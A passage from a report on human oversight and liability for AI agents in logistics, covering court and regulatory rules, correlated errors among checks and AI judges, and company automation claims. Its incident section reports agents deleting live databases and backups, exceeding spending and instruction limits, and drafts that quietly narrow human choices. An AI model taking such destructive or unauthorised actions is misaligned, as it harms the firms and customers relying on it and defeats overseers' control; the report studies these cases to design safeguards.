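In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia took the airline to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". It held Air Canada responsible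 for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot, and awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

Moffatt v. Air Canada is a small-claims decision. In an email to a legal mailing list, Hedley (2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*) called it low-level and its analysis rather superficial. But the result isn't surprising. Sookman (2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*) describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

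A freight customer might find it harder to win than Moffatt did. Moffatt's claim depended on reasonable reliance, and a shipper with a signed contract may struggle to show that it reasonably relied on a chatbot's offer of a different rate. Air Canada also cited its contract terms in its defence, but this failed because it never gave the tribunal a copy of them. A freight company that submitted its contract might succeed with that defence.

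### Orders that nobody meant to send

For contracts, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL, 2024), sets out the main rules clearly. It is a template and has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

Under Article 5, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute an automated action. If they haven't, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. Under Article 10, using an automated system doesn't by itself excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking a legal rule.

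Adding more layers wouldn't change this. According to UNCITRAL's guide to the law, a system still counts as automated when a person oversees it, and it may combine deterministic and non-deterministic components. A layered design fits that description well. The guide also separates attribution from liability. Article 7 establishes whose order it was, while other law governs whether that party has to pay.

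Suppose a shop's purchasing model orders 1,200 cases of shampoo from its supplier instead of 1,200 bottles. Article 7 attributes the order to the shop. But under Article 8, an optional provision, the supplier can't rely on the order if the shop could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the shop didn't expect it.

It is fairly easy to judge what the supplier could reasonably have expected if it has sold the shop about 100 cases a week for a year. It is harder to judge this for the shop. If the shop's own logs show that the model often confuses cases with bottles, the supplier can argue that the shop should have expected this mistake. Careful monitoring could therefore weaken the shop's defence unless the shop also fixes what it finds. Not monitoring wouldn't necessarily help, because the question is what the shop could reasonably have expected,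 whether or not it did.

The situation is stranger if the supplier's software accepts the order automatically, because then nobody on either side has read it. UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a party's state of mind from the design of its system and the circumstances in which the party put it into operation, but decided to leave the matter to judges. Firms that trade through agents would do better to settle the matter in their contract, for example by requiring a person on each side to confirm any order above three times the usual quantity.

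### A licensed person who has to supervise

Attributing an order to a firm doesn't ensure that anyone competent checked it. US customs law goes further for customs brokers, who, unlike freight brokers, prepare and file import documents for other companies. Individual customs brokers must pass an exam and hold a federal licence.

eCFR's *Customs Brokers* requires a licensed broker to exercise "responsible supervision and control" over the firm's customs business. The firm also needs enough licensed brokers for the complexity of the work. The regulation lists 13 factors that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) may consider, including staff training, written instructions, the share of filings that CBP rejects and how often a licensed broker audits the work.

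None of the 13 factors mentions AI, but the list is open-ended and several would easily apply to it. For example, a broker could track how often filings a model drafted are rejected, and have a licensed person audit a sample every week. This is closer to supervising the work than to approving every filing.

CBP gave some guidance on AI in a January 2026 ruling about an unlicensed foreign company. The company's platform read shipping documents and suggested tariff codes, which determine the duty on a product. According to *Even AI Needs a License* (Diaz and Pirson, 2026), CBP ruled that an unlicensed company can't decide which data go into an import filing, whether by hand or with software. Its AI tool may suggest codes only up to six digits, because choosing the remaining digits for goods to be imported generally requires a licence. Barnes Richardson adds that CBP would object even to a permitted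 tool if the tool influenced how brokers on the same platform prepared their documents.

Diaz and Pirson conclude that AI can't replace US brokers in administrative or analytical work. Their conclusion is broader than the ruling they describe, which concerned an unlicensed company. Their account doesn't rule out a licensed broker using a similar tool and checking its output.

A software company can't avoid needing a licence by having a licensed broker file what its software produces without really checking it. In an earlier case cited in a CBP ruling, a software company needed a licence because its software would direct the broker, who would do nothing "other than the act of filing itself".

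### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Software that isn't part of a physical product counts as high-risk only if its use is on a fixed list in Annex III. The list doesn't include quoting a freight rate or reordering shampoo, but it does include managing workers, which is the main way the Act applies to logistics.

Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* lists systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and systems that monitor or evaluate performance at work. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* also mentions tools that determine pay or affect whether somebody keeps their job. These categories would probably cover a program that gives the best routes to drivers with high acceptance rates, or one that scores warehouse pickers on their speed,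 but probably not one that gives each load to the nearest suitable truck.

Adding a human approver doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), because classification depends on the system's intended purpose. The draft also assesses a system split into components, including linked agents, as a whole. If a language model scores drivers, a solver builds the rota from the scores and a manager signs it off, the model and the solver count as a single high-risk system.

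Systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover profiling, which would include most scoring of individual workers. A vendor that relies on the exemption must still register the system in an EU database.

Article 14 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article requires a person to approve every shift or task, but a manager who oversees a rota must be able to change it if it is unfair.

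These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published that July postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains.

| System | Date or change |
|---|---|
| Chatbots, which must disclose that they are AI | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Annex III systems, including worker management | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
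| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |
| AI safety components in machinery | Mostly moved to the separate Machinery Regulation |

The last row matters for warehouses with robots or self-driving forklifts. A freight company that answers customers with a chatbot must already disclose it, while one that ranks its pickers by speed has another year to prepare for the high-risk rules.

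The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 separately protects couriers who work through an app. Platforms must have enough competent people to oversee their automated systems, and those people must have the power to override decisions and be protected from dismissal for doing so. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a human review of important decisions.

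The directive is in some ways stricter than Article 14, because it reserves certain decisions for people instead of only requiring that someone be able to intervene. But it covers only work organised through digital platforms, so it usually excludes drivers employed by an ordinary haulier. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private platform.

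### The moral crumple zone

All of these rules put a person near the system, which creates a risk for that person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame even when they had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

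One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Official accounts stressed operator error, but a control-room light had misled the operators. It showed only that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, and they took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another case is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to handle a situation that automation had given them little practice for.

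A freight dispatcher could easily end up in the same position. Suppose one of the two reviewers in the earlier example approves carrier A after reading some 200 other cases that day, on a screen that shows the price in large type but puts the rating in a submenu. After the crash, the record will show that the dispatcher approved the carrier, but probably not that the firm set a target of two minutes per case. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, so treating each of them as unusually careless makes little sense.

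Elish's argument is about operators who are blamed for more than they could control. Operators can still be at fault. A dispatcher who sees a red warning, has time to read it and approves the load anyway has made a bad decision. Whether the argument applies depends on how much control the operator had, and the facts needed to judge that are often missing from the record.

### The case for naming an approver

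A firm could respond by naming no individuals and holding only the company responsible. That would protect dispatchers, but it would also remove the benefits of having a named approver. Someone needs clear authority to refuse a load, and if five people can each approve it, each may assume that another has checked. A named approver can also tell an investigator what they saw and why they agreed, which a language model can't reliably do.

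It is less clear that naming the person responsible makes people more accurate. Bonuses made no consistent difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment, and the threat of blame might do no better. That threat could also push approvers to refuse anything unusual, because nobody investigates the loads they refuse.

The customs rules suggest a way to keep a named person responsible without blaming them for failures they had little control over. The rules attach a duty to a licensed person, but they also require enough licensed brokers for the work and take training, instructions and audits into account. If an importer's filings are wrong because one broker had more work than one person could supervise, the staffing is evidence against the firm. A freight company could copy this by recording, next to each approver's name, how many cases that person handled that day and what the screen displayed.

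### Dividing the responsibility

No statute divides responsibility for a freight agent among everyone involved. A sensible division would hold people answerable for the things they could have changed.

| Who | What they control | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, such as a dispatcher | A single decision, using the facts on the screen | Ignoring a clear warning, or approving without looking |
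| Process owner, the manager in charge of the workflow | The rules, the limits, the screen and the length of the queue | A missing rule, a hidden rating or an unreadable queue |
| Deploying firm | The budget, the staffing, the bonuses and the choice of system | Harm to outsiders, and the decision to automate |
| Vendor | The model or software and its documentation | Defects and limits it didn't disclose |

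If carrier A's rating was prominent and the dispatcher had plenty of time, the dispatcher bears much of the blame inside the firm. If the rating was in a submenu, the process owner bears most of it. If the vendor's latest update turned "conditional" into a blank field, and the software treated a blank as a pass, the vendor has a lot to explain. So does the process owner, because a check should not pass a carrier when its data are missing.

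Montgomery would not need to establish how responsibility was divided within the firm before suing the broker. Employers are usually liable for mistakes their employees make at work, and the broker chose the software. The internal division matters afterwards, when the firm decides whom to discipline, what to fix and whether to seek money from the vendor.

Getting that money may be difficult. UNCITRAL's Model Law leaves a firm's claims against its software provider to other law, so recovery depends largely on their contract. If the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees, a broker paying $50,000 a year could recover only a small part of the damages for a lost leg. The broker would have to negotiate a higher cap before signing, or buy insurance that covers automated decisions.

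In a small brokerage, the same person may own the firm, write the rules and approve the loads. The person blamed for a bad decision is then usually the one who controlled it, so the moral crumple zone is less of a worry. It becomes a problem when the firm grows, hires a dispatcher to clear the queue and leaves the rules to somebody who no longer reads the cases.

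## Which failures does no single layer prevent?

A load can go wrong even when the model reads the email correctly, the checks run as designed and the dispatcher is attentive. All three may rely on the same stock count or rule book, and an error in either can get past every layer.

### The truck that had already come

Suppose a less-than-truckload (LTL) carrier, which combines freight from many customers on one truck, collects three pallets, but the confirmation gets lost between two computer systems. The broker's transportation management system (TMS) still lists the pickup as missed, so a model proposes sending another truck. The proposal passes the checks because the shipment is listed as open and the address is valid. A dispatcher approves it, and the second driver arrives to find nothing to collect.

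According to FreightWaves' *How C.H. Robinson is using AI to fix LTL's missed pickup problem*, staff often tendered a shipment again when they couldn't confirm its status. C.H. Robinson now has one AI agent ask the carrier what happened and another choose the next step. The company reports that the agents handle 95% of its missed-pickup checks and that wasted return trips have fallen by 42%. The 42% figure also covers trips for freight that wasn't ready, so it doesn't show how many lost confirmations the agents caught.

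Asking first pays off if it costs less than the mistakes it prevents. If the record is wrong with probability $q$, acting on a wrong record costs $H$ and finding out costs $k$, the firm should ask whenever

$$k < qH$$

For example, if one in ten pickups recorded as missed actually happened and a wasted trip costs $200, checking with the carrier is worth up to $20. Having a person wait on hold can easily cost more than that. An automated call probably doesn't, so making these calls is a good job for a model, even at a firm that won't let it book anything.

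Old documents cause the same trouble as lost confirmations. Mercury, which ships temperature-controlled medical devices and biological samples, uses a chatbot to answer its logistics coordinators' questions. TechTarget reports that the first version failed because it drew on outdated files that contradicted newer ones. Mercury then disconnected the chatbot from its wider data and rebuilt it on verified, current documents. Its chief executive says this made the chatbot reliable, but gives no error rates. The fix needs upkeep, because a contract verified in March may expire in June, and an expired rate looks like a valid one. Each document therefore needs an owner and an expiry date.

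Mondaq's *Agentic AI Liability In Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions* describes a hypothetical agent that mistakes a data lag for a delayed shipment and pays for air freight, after which the original goods arrive on time. To reduce this risk, the software should treat a truck's location as unknown if its last GPS position is six hours old, and ask the carrier before anyone spends money.

TechRadar's *AI agents shouldn’t run your supply chain* argues that AI needs continuous physical sensing before it can run a supply chain. The author works for Wiliot, which sells tracking technology and would benefit from that conclusion. The article's other argument is stronger and doesn't promote Wiliot's products. A firm may be building up stock for a promotion that few employees know about, or tolerating a late supplier because of a delicate negotiation. A sensor can confirm that 500 cases are on a shelf,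 but not that the sales director has promised them to someone. Managers could address some of these cases by putting a hold on the record, such as "don't replace this supplier before 1 March", without explaining why.

### Nike's planning software

Nike had inventory problems in 2000 and 2001 that involved no language model. In 1999 it had begun installing demand and supply planning software from i2 Technologies while still running its old order systems. It ended up with too many of some shoes and too few of others, and expected to lose up to $100 million in sales in one quarter. i2 blamed the way Nike had customised the software.

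CIO's *Nike Rebounds* describes the faults, using documents from shareholders' lawsuits against the companies. One i2 program predicted demand and another planned production, but they used different business rules and stored data in different formats. The system ignored some orders and duplicated others. It also deleted ordering data six to eight weeks after entry, so planners couldn't look up what they had asked each factory to make. Factories received far too many orders for Air Garnetts, and orders for Air Jordans disappeared.

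Lawsuits are one-sided, but Nike conceded much of this. According to CIO, Nike said that the software was slow, buggy and poorly integrated, and that its planners had too little training. Staff had to download data from one program and load it into the other by hand, sometimes every week, and consultants built databases to bypass parts of the i2 software. Nike's manufacturing cycle took nine months, so mistakes in factory orders could affect shops long after Nike had fixed the software.

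A layered design would probably keep programs like these, because they do the calculation. Keeping a language model away from them wouldn't have prevented any of the order errors. A reconciliation check might have prevented some by comparing the orders that left the planning program with those the factories received. The check has to compare each product separately. If the plan calls for 10,000 pairs each of two shoes and the factories receive orders for 16,000 and 4,000, the total is still 20,000, so a check on the total would miss the error.

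Reconciliation doesn't detect orders for shoes that customers don't want. *Nike Rebounds* suggests that if Nike made a strategic mistake, it was trusting software to predict demand. Running the new planner alongside the old system for a season, without sending the new planner's orders, might have exposed both problems. A Nike manager admitted that the company could probably have taken more time. Another said that the i2 project had seemed easy because it was small compared with the rest of Nike's new supply chain system.

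### Two checks with one blind spot

As with the pairs of AI checkers described earlier, two checks that each miss 10% of wrong proposals together let through 1% if their misses are independent and 10% if they miss the same ones. Real checks usually fall in between, and one common reason is that they rely on the same record. Suppose 2 of every 100 wrong proposals rest on a false stock count that every check reads, so no check can catch them. Each check also misses 8 of the other 98, independently of the other checks.

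| Number of checks | Share that gets through if all misses are independent | Share that gets through with the false stock count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% |

The share of errors that every check misses never falls below 2%, however many checks the firm adds. With four checks, multiplying their miss rates understates the risk by a factor of 200, and recounting the stock would reduce the risk more than adding a fifth check.

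Conventional code can have this problem too. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software very reliable by having separate teams write the same program and choosing the result by a vote among the versions' outputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. As the engineer Jack Ganssle recounts, 27 programmers each wrote a version from the same requirements, and each version went through a million tests. Many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs, and the researchers rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level. Two freight programmers who read the same vague rule about "maximum weight" could make the same mistake.

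Language models share errors even when different companies build them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped.

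Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on what this does to a panel of AI judges. If $n$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, they contain about as much independent evidence as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

judges. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5. Three much stronger models (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91–93% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56 and together they were worth only 1.4. They made the same errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

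Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent evidence but less accurate decisions than using only the strong ones. A panel of eleven models provided as much evidence as 3.8 independent judges, and its majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three strong models. Adding a different type of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that they tended to make mistakes in the same places.

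A firm can also create shared errors by letting models write its records. If a model files a corrosive liquid under "cleaning supplies", a later check on a truck booking that relies on that category could approve the load. Gael De Martelaere, chief procurement officer at the chemicals maker Hexion, told TechTarget that AI increasingly generates the data that AI decisions depend on, and had no answer to how firms can trust the results. Firms should mark which fields a model wrote and not count them as independent evidence.

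The firm can measure the overlap fairly easily by sending 200 proposals it knows to be wrong through all its checks in a test copy of the system and counting how many get past every one. If too many do, the next check it adds should use information the existing checks don't use, such as the weight from a scale at the gate or the driver's pallet count.

### When a draft becomes the decision

A model can gain authority that no one granted it when people choose only from the options it lists. In the Dallas example, carrier A had a conditional safety rating, B had a satisfactory one and C had none. If B's offer were in an attachment that the model missed, its draft would list only A and C. A dispatcher with ten minutes left might then pick C. The log would record a human decision, even though the model had left out B, the best option, before the dispatcher chose.

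This can build up slowly. If the drafts are good for six months, dispatchers stop opening the carriers' emails. Their manager notices how quickly they work and gives them more loads, which leaves them no time to open the emails. The written policy hasn't changed. The shopper in Landymore's story had also formally approved his order, since he checked out the 72 eggs himself.

Amazon had a much more expensive failure of this kind in March 2026, when its shopping site suffered several outages. The Indian Express' *Amazon looks to add stricter checks after outages* gives reported internal figures. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times and Amazon lost 120,000 orders. The company's AI coding tool was named as one of the main contributors. On 5 March, US orders fell by 99% and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. A key factor was an unapproved change to the live site.

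Amazon disputes much of the coverage, saying that only one incident involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites reporting that an internal document had linked a pattern of incidents to AI-assisted changes, and that the reference was gone before staff met to discuss the incidents.

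Even by Amazon's own account, the tool's advice came from a stale record and took effect because an engineer trusted it. Amazon also says its systems let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. Releasing such a change to 1% of shoppers first could have prevented most of the damage to everyone else.

For carrier selection, ordinary software should list every offer from the TMS and inbox, so that the dispatcher also sees the ones the model didn't recommend. Each month, the firm can also have a dispatcher decide 50 loads from the original emails before seeing the model's drafts. If the decisions nearly always match the drafts, the firm could openly let software approve that kind of load within tight limits. If they often differ but dispatchers still approve almost every draft, the model is making decisions the firm never meant to delegate.

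### Rules written for calmer weeks

Chris Burchett of Blue Yonder, a supply chain software company, told TechTarget that software can reliably automate structured work such as loading and routing trucks, but that agents struggle when conditions change. Fixed rules around an agent also work poorly when conditions change. If a port closes, the right response may be to order three months' stock from a new supplier through a different port, but a sensible set of rules would block the quantity, the supplier and the port.

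The review queue then becomes the bottleneck. In the invented example of 10,000 proposals, the checks flagged 3% of the good ones and sent 464 cases to human reviewers. If a port closure makes 20% of the good ones look unusual, the reviewers get 2,130 cases. At two minutes each, that is 71 hours of work for a team that had been handling 15.5 hours.

Staff will find ways around this. A buyer might split a large order into several that stay under the limit, or phone the supplier and enter the order the next day. Until the buyer enters it, the system of record is missing an order, and the planning software may order the same goods again.

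The FreightWaves opinion piece *Don't Get in Trouble Again, C.H. Robinson* warns that rigid pass-or-fail rules for choosing carriers can exclude much of a broker's available capacity and still fail to show whether a carrier suits a particular load. It recommends that a person ask why a carrier has no inspections or only recently got its licence to operate, and write down the reasoning. This discretion is sensible in a normal week, but in a shortage it lets a tired dispatcher talk themselves into hiring a dangerous carrier because no other truck is available.

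A firm can avoid making that choice under pressure by deciding beforehand which limits it may loosen. It might allow changes to the limits on order quantities and choice of port, but not to those on carrier safety, hazardous goods or suppliers' bank details. A named manager could then loosen one limit for 72 hours, after which software would restore it automatically. No list of limits will cover every disruption, so the firm also needs people who can still book freight by hand.

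### Incidents in business systems

Most well-documented cases of agents damaging live systems involve coding agents. One of the closest to logistics happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds on 24 April 2026. Rental firms lost reservations, and some couldn't find the records of customers who had come to collect a car.

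The cloud provider's software had received a valid request and carried it out. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, says in The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* that there was no confirmation step, that nothing restricted what the access token could do, and that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that PocketOS recovered its data two days later.

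*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Among the reports that made clear whether the owner could recover the data, 23% described a total loss and 17% a partial loss.

Overspending is easier to miss. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) covers 547 confirmed safety failures from public reports about coding tools, 326 of them rated high or critical. In one, an agent set up an unnecessarily expensive database, which the developer didn't notice for six months. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an AI coding project whose $1.8 million bill went unnoticed for nearly five months. Agents have also sometimes exceeded limits set in their instructions.

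*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of such incidents and tests the reported causes. It includes the 2025 case in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on changes. The "Missing limit" column in the table is partly inference, especially for Amazon.

| Case | Harm | Missing limit | Source |
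|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Live database and backups deleted | A token that can't delete, and backups under a separate credential | Live Science |
| Replit | Live database deleted | Separate databases for testing and live use | Wang and colleagues |
| Developer's database | A bill of $2,400 instead of about $30 | A monthly spending cap | Al Hasan and Biswas |
| Amazon's coding project | A bill of $1.8 million | A spending cap with an alert | Udinmwen |

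Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues collected, 62 had no attacker, and only 2 involved prompt injection. In 23, the agent acted on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy. In another 21, it took a high-impact action that would normally need a confirmation or a limit. Dramatic incidents are more likely to be reported publicly, so the true proportions may differ, but defences against hostile text would not have prevented most of these cases.

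To test the causes, the researchers rebuilt 96 incidents in simulation and ran five 2026 models on them. The models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs. With only the hazard removed, they did so in at most 1%. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, still caused harm in 12% of runs on the cases it could complete.

In the cases that the agents got wrong most often, they still caused harm in 67% to 80% of runs when the rule was repeated in the user's message. A warning after each tool's output that named the hazard and its consequence worked better. It cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful runs to 1 in 40, though other models still caused harm in up to 62% of runs. In freight, such a warning might be "this tender will send a second truck for the same pallets" rather than the vaguer "avoid duplicate bookings".

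Requiring a user's confirmation prevented all harm in 135 runs. But the simulated user approved only actions that the task called for, and real reviewers are far less reliable. With confirmation, GPT-5.6-luna finished only 7 of 27 tasks, compared with 94 of 234 without a defence. Tracking the source of each piece of data, as the FIDES design does, also prevented all harm in the standard tests and let most tasks finish. But it failed in 3 of 62 runs when the researchers adapted the cases to get around it.

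## How far do logistics companies let models act, and should the separation loosen?

Asking a person to confirm every action prevents a lot of harm but leaves work unfinished, and some large logistics companies no longer do it for routine tasks. C.H. Robinson, the broker in the Montgomery case, makes the boldest public claim, reporting that its software handles 92% of one class of shipments "autonomously".

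### What the 92% could mean

In fourth-party logistics (4PL), one company runs a customer's whole transport operation and hires the carriers and other logistics firms. C.H. Robinson launched the Lean AI Planner for this work in August 2025. The company described it as a service model, "not a single tool", in which dozens of agents work alongside its staff (C.H. Robinson, 2025).

According to C.H. Robinson (2026), the technology now handles 92% of 4PL shipments from order creation through tendering, routing, delivery, exceptions and carrier payment. These are only some of the roughly 37 million shipments the company manages each year. In FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson’s next AI step*, Jordan Kass, who runs the division responsible, links the 92% figure to that division's 4PL customers. He expects the tools to reach the separate, traditional brokerage business later.

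C.H. Robinson doesn't define "autonomously" in its announcements. If the Planner tenders a load, the carrier cancels, an employee phones around for another truck, and the Planner does the rest, it's unclear whether that load counts as handled autonomously.

| Possible meaning of "autonomous" | Does this shipment count? |
|---|---|
| No employee touched the shipment at any step | No |
| No employee had to approve a step in advance | Yes |
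| The Planner coordinated the steps, whoever did them | Yes |

C.H. Robinson's *Lean AI supply chain orchestration* uses the phrase "orchestrated autonomously", which fits the loosest meaning as well as the strictest. The strictest would be impressive, because each of the five stages the company lists after order creation would have to run without people about 98.3% of the time, assuming that interventions at different stages are independent.

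A system can be autonomous in even the strictest sense and still have a layered design. In the invented example of 10,000 proposals, 9,536 went to execution without a person seeing them. That firm could truthfully advertise that it handles 95% of its work autonomously, even though conventional software had checked every proposal.

### Who sets the price

C.H. Robinson's May 2026 slides, *LeanAI*, are more informative than the headline figure because they show who does what within each task.

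| Task | What staff do | What the software does | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price quote | Set the pricing strategy and give feedback | An agent reads the request, gets a price from a pricing engine and emails it | 32 seconds |
| Order from an email | Set up and maintain the order models | An agent interprets the email and enters the order | 90 seconds |
| Pickup or delivery appointment | Set up a model for each location | AI and data science tools choose a time and request it | 1 minute |
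| Missed LTL pickup | Handle exceptions | One agent phones the carrier and another picks the next step | Not given |

C.H. Robinson's quoting agent gets its price from a "Dynamic Pricing Engine", which uses AI to work out a competitive price from market data, according to the company's technology chief, Mike Neill, in FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson deploys a suite of AI agents into Navisphere*. The engine can still be wrong, since its price is partly a prediction, but customers can't use a persuasive email to talk it into a discount the way they could with Anthropic's shopkeeper.

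The slides label one step of the quoting process "human in the loop". In that step, the account team gives feedback after the quote has gone out rather than approving it beforehand, so a customer could accept a bad price before anyone at C.H. Robinson had read it.

Orders work similarly. *AI Supercharges Supply Chain Management at C.H. Robinson*, from the US manufacturers' association NAM, quotes the company's Megan Orth on how an agent reads an email, looks up missing details and creates the order. Staff guide each agent closely at first and less over time, and the agent flags unusual cases for a person. So for price quotes, at least, "autonomous" means that people at C.H. Robinson no longer routinely approve each one, but the reading is still separate from the calculation.

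The company's newer product, the Lean AI Engineer, studies the results of shipments and, in Kass's words, "adapts logic". The published examples, including Kass's in FreightWaves, are recommendations to customers rather than cases of software rewriting its own rules. One customer learned that shipping once a week would cut its loads by 17% across 20 locations and save over $1 million a year. Another could cut its loads by 81% by having one pickup serve three delivery locations. Computer Weekly's *Tracking AI in the supply chain* reported the $1 million as a saving the customer had already "realised", but C.H. Robinson's release describes only what the change would save.

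If the Engineer changes the Planner's rules on live freight, somebody should approve each change, because a bad rule affects every later shipment. The company doesn't say who approves them.

C.H. Robinson's executives differ in how they describe the role of people. *Lean AI supply chain orchestration*, which carries Kass's name, promises a platform that can plan, execute and resolve exceptions "without human intervention". In *AI is powerful. Human expertise makes it matter*, the chief executive, Bozeman (2026), writes that tariff changes, port closures and sudden truck shortages still require human judgement. Fortune (2026) quotes Bozeman as saying, "we will never get away from the human in the loop." These statements are consistent only if "human intervention" excludes setting the strategy and dealing with the other 8%.

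### What C.H. Robinson doesn't disclose

C.H. Robinson (2026) analysed truckload shipments from January 2024 to January 2026. When AI agents handled the orders and appointments, freight got to market 11% faster on average, and on-time pickups were 7% better. These results are associations. If the agents take the tidy orders and flag the messy ones for staff, their shipments will look better even if they add nothing. Randomly assigning orders to agents or staff, as Alibaba did with its packing instructions, would be much more convincing.

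Neither number measures mistakes. The AI risk section of C.H. Robinson's *2025 Annual Report* warns investors of possible litigation, regulatory scrutiny and security risks, but gives no error rates.

| Missing information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Wrong bookings, prices and payments per 10,000, and their cost | A shipment can run without a person and still go wrong |
| How often staff override or reverse an agent | Frequent reversals would mean that people still do much of the work |
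| Which checks run before a tender or payment, and with what limits | The checks may deserve much of the credit |
| Which shipments make up the other 8% | They may include most of the expensive or dangerous freight |

In the same Computer Weekly article, Thomas O'Connor of the research firm Gartner says that AI is at the "peak of inflated expectations" and that many organisations struggle with definitions. O'Connor was talking about AI in general, but the 92% figure is a good example of the problem.

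### Uber Freight's shadow mode

Uber Freight, another large US freight company, has said more about how it tests a model before trusting it. Val Marchevsky, its technology chief, told a 2026 conference that the company runs less proven models in shadow mode, according to FreightWaves. A new routing model, for example, runs in parallel with the old system, but no truck follows its choices. The company then compares them with the old system's choices.

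Suppose a firm runs a model in shadow mode on 1,000 loads, and the model chooses the same carrier as the dispatcher on 940. The 60 disagreements are the most useful, because people can review each one and decide who was right. The 940 matches are weaker evidence of good choices than they seem, since the model and the dispatcher may have relied on the same outdated rate.

Shadow mode also can't show how other people would have reacted to the model's decisions. If the model would have offered a carrier $1,500 and the dispatcher paid $1,620, nobody knows whether the carrier would have taken the lower offer. The method works best for tasks whose answers can be looked up, such as reading the weight off a delivery document, and worst for negotiation.

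Marchevsky also said that language models work best in predictable, bounded settings and that people should be involved elsewhere. Standard benchmarks predicted performance at Uber Freight so poorly that the company built its own.

Its first clear success was in processing delivery documents. The team started with one type of document, and early results were "not amazing". It eventually split the task among several models, which eliminated more than half of the manual work. Marchevsky didn't give an error rate.

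By March 2026 the system, called DocAI, was authorising payments. According to Uber Freight, DocAI uses several language models to read a document, matches the contents to company data and triggers payment without human involvement. Staff see only complex or escalated cases. Food Logistics' *Uber Freight Reveals Touchless Payment Solution* quotes the company's aim of changing a load's default status from "manual review required" to "auto-approve".

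Payments are among the hardest actions to reverse, but this payment is for a load that Uber Freight has already booked, and checking the carrier's document against the company's own records can catch an excessive claim. Extra charges, such as a fee for a driver's waiting time, are riskier because the carrier's document may be the main evidence that the driver waited.

### Buying transport and running warehouses

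Uber Freight's procurement tools leave more to people. Shippers use its platform, Uber Freight Exchange, to collect carriers' bids for contracts. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) describes a feature that lets a shipper's team compare several ways of awarding the contracts, with the cost, service level and mix of carriers for each. After the award, the team can export the results to any TMS. The software does the calculation and the shipper chooses, which is close to the layered design. Uber Freight also lists a procurement agent that helps find trucks, but the description doesn't specify whether the agent can commit to a price.

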